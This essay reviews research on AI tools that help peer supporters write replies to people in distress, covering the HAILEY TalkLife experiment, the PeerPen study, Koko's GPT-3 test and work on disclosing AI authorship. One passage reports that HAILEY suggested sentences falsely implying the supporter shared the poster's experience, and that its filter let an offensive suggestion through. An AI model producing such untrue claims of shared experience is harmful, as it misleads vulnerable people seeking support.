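A listener can let a language model suggest part of a message and then decide what to send. In an experiment with 300 TalkLife users, other users rated replies written with this kind of help as slightly more empathic than replies written without it. The experiment did not test whether people in distress felt better. If they learn that a machine helped, the reply may lose more value than the better wording added. Some platforms, including 7 Cups, already offer such help.

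### From draft to suggestion

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, built a tool called HAILEY that suggests edits to replies as people write them. When a supporter starts to answer a post, a prompt above the text box offers help. If the supporter clicks on it, a language model uses the post and the draft to suggest sentences to add or replacements for existing ones. The supporter can accept a change with one click, reword it, ignore it or ask for different suggestions.

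Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026, *PEERPEN*) tested PeerPen, a tool that can also write the first draft, on a copy of Reddit's comment page. Its "Generate" button writes a whole reply from the post, and "Improve" revises whatever is already in the box. For a revision, one model rewrites the whole reply, then a second pass splits the differences between the rewrite and the draft into separate changes that the supporter can accept or reject. Both features run on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, further trained on exchanges from a Reddit forum about suicide and on its members' votes.

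In an invented example, a woman writes that her father no longer recognises her. A listener drafts, "Don't be sad, at least he's still with you." The tool suggests replacing "Don't be sad" with "That must hurt so much" and adding two sentences, "Have you thought about a support group?" and "I went through this with my own dad." The listener accepts the replacement, but asks how today's visit went instead of asking about a support group. He rejects the sentence about his own dad because his father is well. He also deletes "at least he's still with you", which the tool had not suggested changing.

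### The TalkLife experiment

Sharma and colleagues recruited participants on TalkLife in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the result concerns a much older kind of model than today's. They randomly assigned 139 people to write with HAILEY and 161 to write alone. Everyone had a short lesson on empathy and then answered ten real posts, which the researchers had filtered to remove mentions of suicide and self-harm. The experiment ran outside the platform, and the people who wrote the posts did not judge the replies.

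Other TalkLife users who compared replies from the two groups rated the reply written with HAILEY more empathic 46.9% of the time, the unaided reply more empathic 37.4% of the time, and the two equal the rest of the time. If the ties are split evenly, the replies written with HAILEY won about 55% of comparisons. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* describes these judges as the recipients of the messages, which makes the result sound like stronger evidence of relief than it is.

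A separate program scored the empathy of each reply from 0 to 6. The average was 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without. The paper reports this as a 20% increase, but the difference is 0.29 points, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. Earlier replies to the same posts on TalkLife had averaged 1.11, so the unaided participants outscored ordinary users by 0.37 points, more than the tool added. Part of that gap may be due to the lesson, and part to the kind of person who volunteers for such a study.

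HAILEY seemed to help most when people found the writing difficult or had no experience of peer support. Among the 91 people who said they had found the writing difficult, scores averaged 1.74 with the tool and 1.25 without it, compared with 1.79 and 1.60 among everyone else. But participants reported this difficulty only at the end, and using HAILEY may have changed who found the task hard. The result for the 95 people with no experience of peer support is more trustworthy, because they reported their inexperience at the start. Their scores were 34% higher with HAILEY, compared with 13% higher for people with experience.

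About a fifth of the listeners offered AI help never asked for it, and their replies were the least empathic, averaging 1.13. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these listeners could have benefited from the tool. But they scored well below the control group, which also wrote without the tool, so they were probably less practised or less interested to begin with.

Some participants avoided HAILEY's suggestions because the wording implied that they had been through the same trouble as the person they were answering. A tired volunteer who accepts such a suggestion tells someone in distress something untrue. The safety filter also missed at least one offensive suggestion from HAILEY, and it missed one post about self-harm because the writer had put spaces between the letters of a word.

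### Less effort, less certain authorship

PeerPen's study was much smaller and examined what it is like to write with AI help. Fifteen US adults who had taken part in online mental health communities each answered four or five real posts during an hour-long video interview. Eight described themselves mainly as observers and said they seldom replied because they were uncomfortable writing to someone in distress.

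Many participants found it easier to start writing with PeerPen, and some said they would be more willing to answer painful posts. This could matter more than better wording, because some of those posts might otherwise get no reply. The TalkLife experiment couldn't measure this benefit because everyone in it had to reply.

The tool created work for other participants. One said its replies didn't match her voice or what she would have told the person, so she had to edit a message she had never wanted to write. Others found the text generic. Participants rated the replies they submitted highly, at about 4.6 out of 5 for empathy, but they were rating messages they had just chosen to send.

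Whether a reply felt like their own depended largely on whether the person or the AI wrote first. People who wrote something and then asked the AI to improve it tended to describe a collaboration, and one put the split at about 50-50. Two who edited an AI-generated draft felt they were cleaning up the machine's work. Similarly, in *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), an experiment on writing about gratitude, people credited themselves with more of the text when the AI guided their writing than when it wrote with them, although they disclosed about as much either way. A reader may therefore not notice this difference, even though it matters a good deal to the writer.

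Five participants were uncomfortable with using AI to answer posts about suicide or other heavy subjects, however good its output. One said, "it just feels like I'm cheating the system, not really helping someone." Another worried that easy replies would let people respond without imagining how the other person felt. Kim and colleagues distinguish between struggling to find words and working out what someone is going through. The first keeps willing people from helping, and a tool can remove it with little loss. The second is part of what makes a reply supportive, and a volunteer who pastes in a generated draft can skip it.

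These participants were more open to the idea than many people in their communities. Several Reddit communities refused to let Kim and colleagues recruit, and some people the researchers approached objected to AI-written support altogether.

### Koko's GPT-3 test

Koko tested AI-written replies with real users in October 2022. Until then, according to Graber-Stiehl (2023), its bot had offered helpers only basic openings such as "I've been there". In the test, helpers could request a full reply from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and then edit, send or reject it. The test covered about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people.

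Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, reported on Twitter on 6 January 2023 that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote on their own, and that response times had halved to well under a minute. He said Koko had nevertheless withdrawn the feature because "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". He added that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty".

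Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress and then told them the truth. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, reported that users had not known in advance. Morris disputed this, telling Vice in *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that Koko had introduced the idea when people joined and that each AI-assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot". In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he said the "people" who had learned the truth were himself and his team. They had come to recognise the bot's style, found it "kind of sterile" and stopped the test after a few days.

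If that is right, the test shows that the people who ran the platform turned against the messages, not that recipients did once they knew. Recipients who could have read the note still gave the assisted messages higher ratings. But Morris published a P value (below .001) and no effect size, so the difference may have been very small. If Koko had compared the 30,000 assisted messages with as many ordinary ones, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations would have been enough to produce that P value. Helpers also chose when to use GPT-3, perhaps for the posts that were easiest to answer, and nobody reported whether recipients' distress fell.

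A note on the message addresses concerns about secrecy better than concerns about consent, because recipients see it only after they have received the reply. They have had no chance to refuse or to learn that the company is running a test. Koko's introduction on the chat service Discord also promised "real people who truly get you". New Scientist reported in *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) that, according to the company's website, most of Koko's users were adolescents.

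Morris argued that the test would have been exempt from the usual informed consent requirement because Koko collected no identifying information and did not plan to publish. No ethics board reviewed the test. The law probably did not require a review, since the US federal rules that critics had in mind apply to federal research, according to a correction to Edwards's article. Luke Stark, who studies information and media, told Vice that deceiving potentially vulnerable people should always raise concern. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the volunteers who chose to send it.

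The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that companies in this field often leave failed experiments unpublished. This weakens Morris's argument, because a company that does not plan to publish may avoid some paperwork, but other platforms cannot learn from its test. Morris later conceded that whether such work should go through ethics review was an important question, and said Koko's clinical advisers would discuss it.

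### Whether disclosure cancels the gain

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) told 261 readers how much AI had been involved in six kinds of writing. Disclosing AI help generally made writers seem less caring, trustworthy, competent and likeable, especially in social and interpersonal writing. Readers mentioned a loss of sincerity and effort. Those who knew more about AI minded less.

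A listener who discloses help from a tool such as HAILEY could easily seem less supportive than one who wrote a plainer message alone. Replies written with HAILEY won 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to an advantage of roughly 0.17 standard deviations if the perceived empathy of replies follows a normal distribution. In the Bing Chat experiment, an AI label lowered the sense of feeling heard by about 0.49. The penalty may be smaller when AI only helps with a reply than when it writes the whole reply, and a newer model may add more than HAILEY did.

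Not disclosing AI help is also risky. Wenger and colleagues describe earlier research in which people found a supposedly human reply less empathic the more AI editing they suspected. PeerPen's participants expected this suspicion to spread, since people who know that a platform offers such a tool may doubt every reply on it, including those that volunteers wrote unaided. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". Their participants were predicting the effect, mostly from the helper's perspective, rather than reporting that it had happened.

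A single label would also fail to distinguish a volunteer who accepted one phrase from one who sent a generated draft unchanged. Kim and colleagues suggest that platforms record whether AI generated a reply, revised it or helped only lightly, and let people say whether they want assisted replies. The second idea seems better for someone in distress, because they can choose once, in advance, instead of judging the sincerity of each message.

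### Practice or dependence

After the TalkLife experiment, 70% of the people offered HAILEY felt more confident about giving support. That is poor evidence of skill, because in the experiment with simulated clients described earlier, novices who practised without feedback became more confident while their empathy declined. Seeing fluent AI advice can also make people doubt their own. Festor and colleagues cite a study in which people thought their own advice less authentic after working with ChatGPT's.

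A tool that corrects drafts could teach listeners, because they see the corrections while thinking about a real person. Five PeerPen participants said it showed them phrases or ideas they would not have thought of, such as asking the poster a question. But PeerPen showed what to change without saying why, so participants had to guess the principle. Kim and colleagues propose adding short reasons, for example that a change softens an instruction, or adding a button that points out problems and leaves the rewriting to the listener. They also cite research in which repeated writing help made some school pupils learning English dependent on it.

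Access to AI suggestions does not guarantee good support. In the study by Sim and colleagues, peer supporters in Singapore had such suggestions, and professionals still criticised them.

None of these studies followed recipients to see whether their distress fell, and Kim and colleagues call for research that includes both sides of the conversation. A platform could randomly assign several hundred listeners to work with or without a tool for three months, tell users whether their listener had the tool, and ask about their mood before and after each chat. It could then switch the tool off for a month and compare the two groups' unaided messages to see whether listeners had learned from it or come to rely on it. Detecting an extra 0.1 standard deviations of relief would take about 1,568 users in each group, and more once differences between listeners are taken into account. For comparison,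 Koko's test reached about 4,000 people in a few days.
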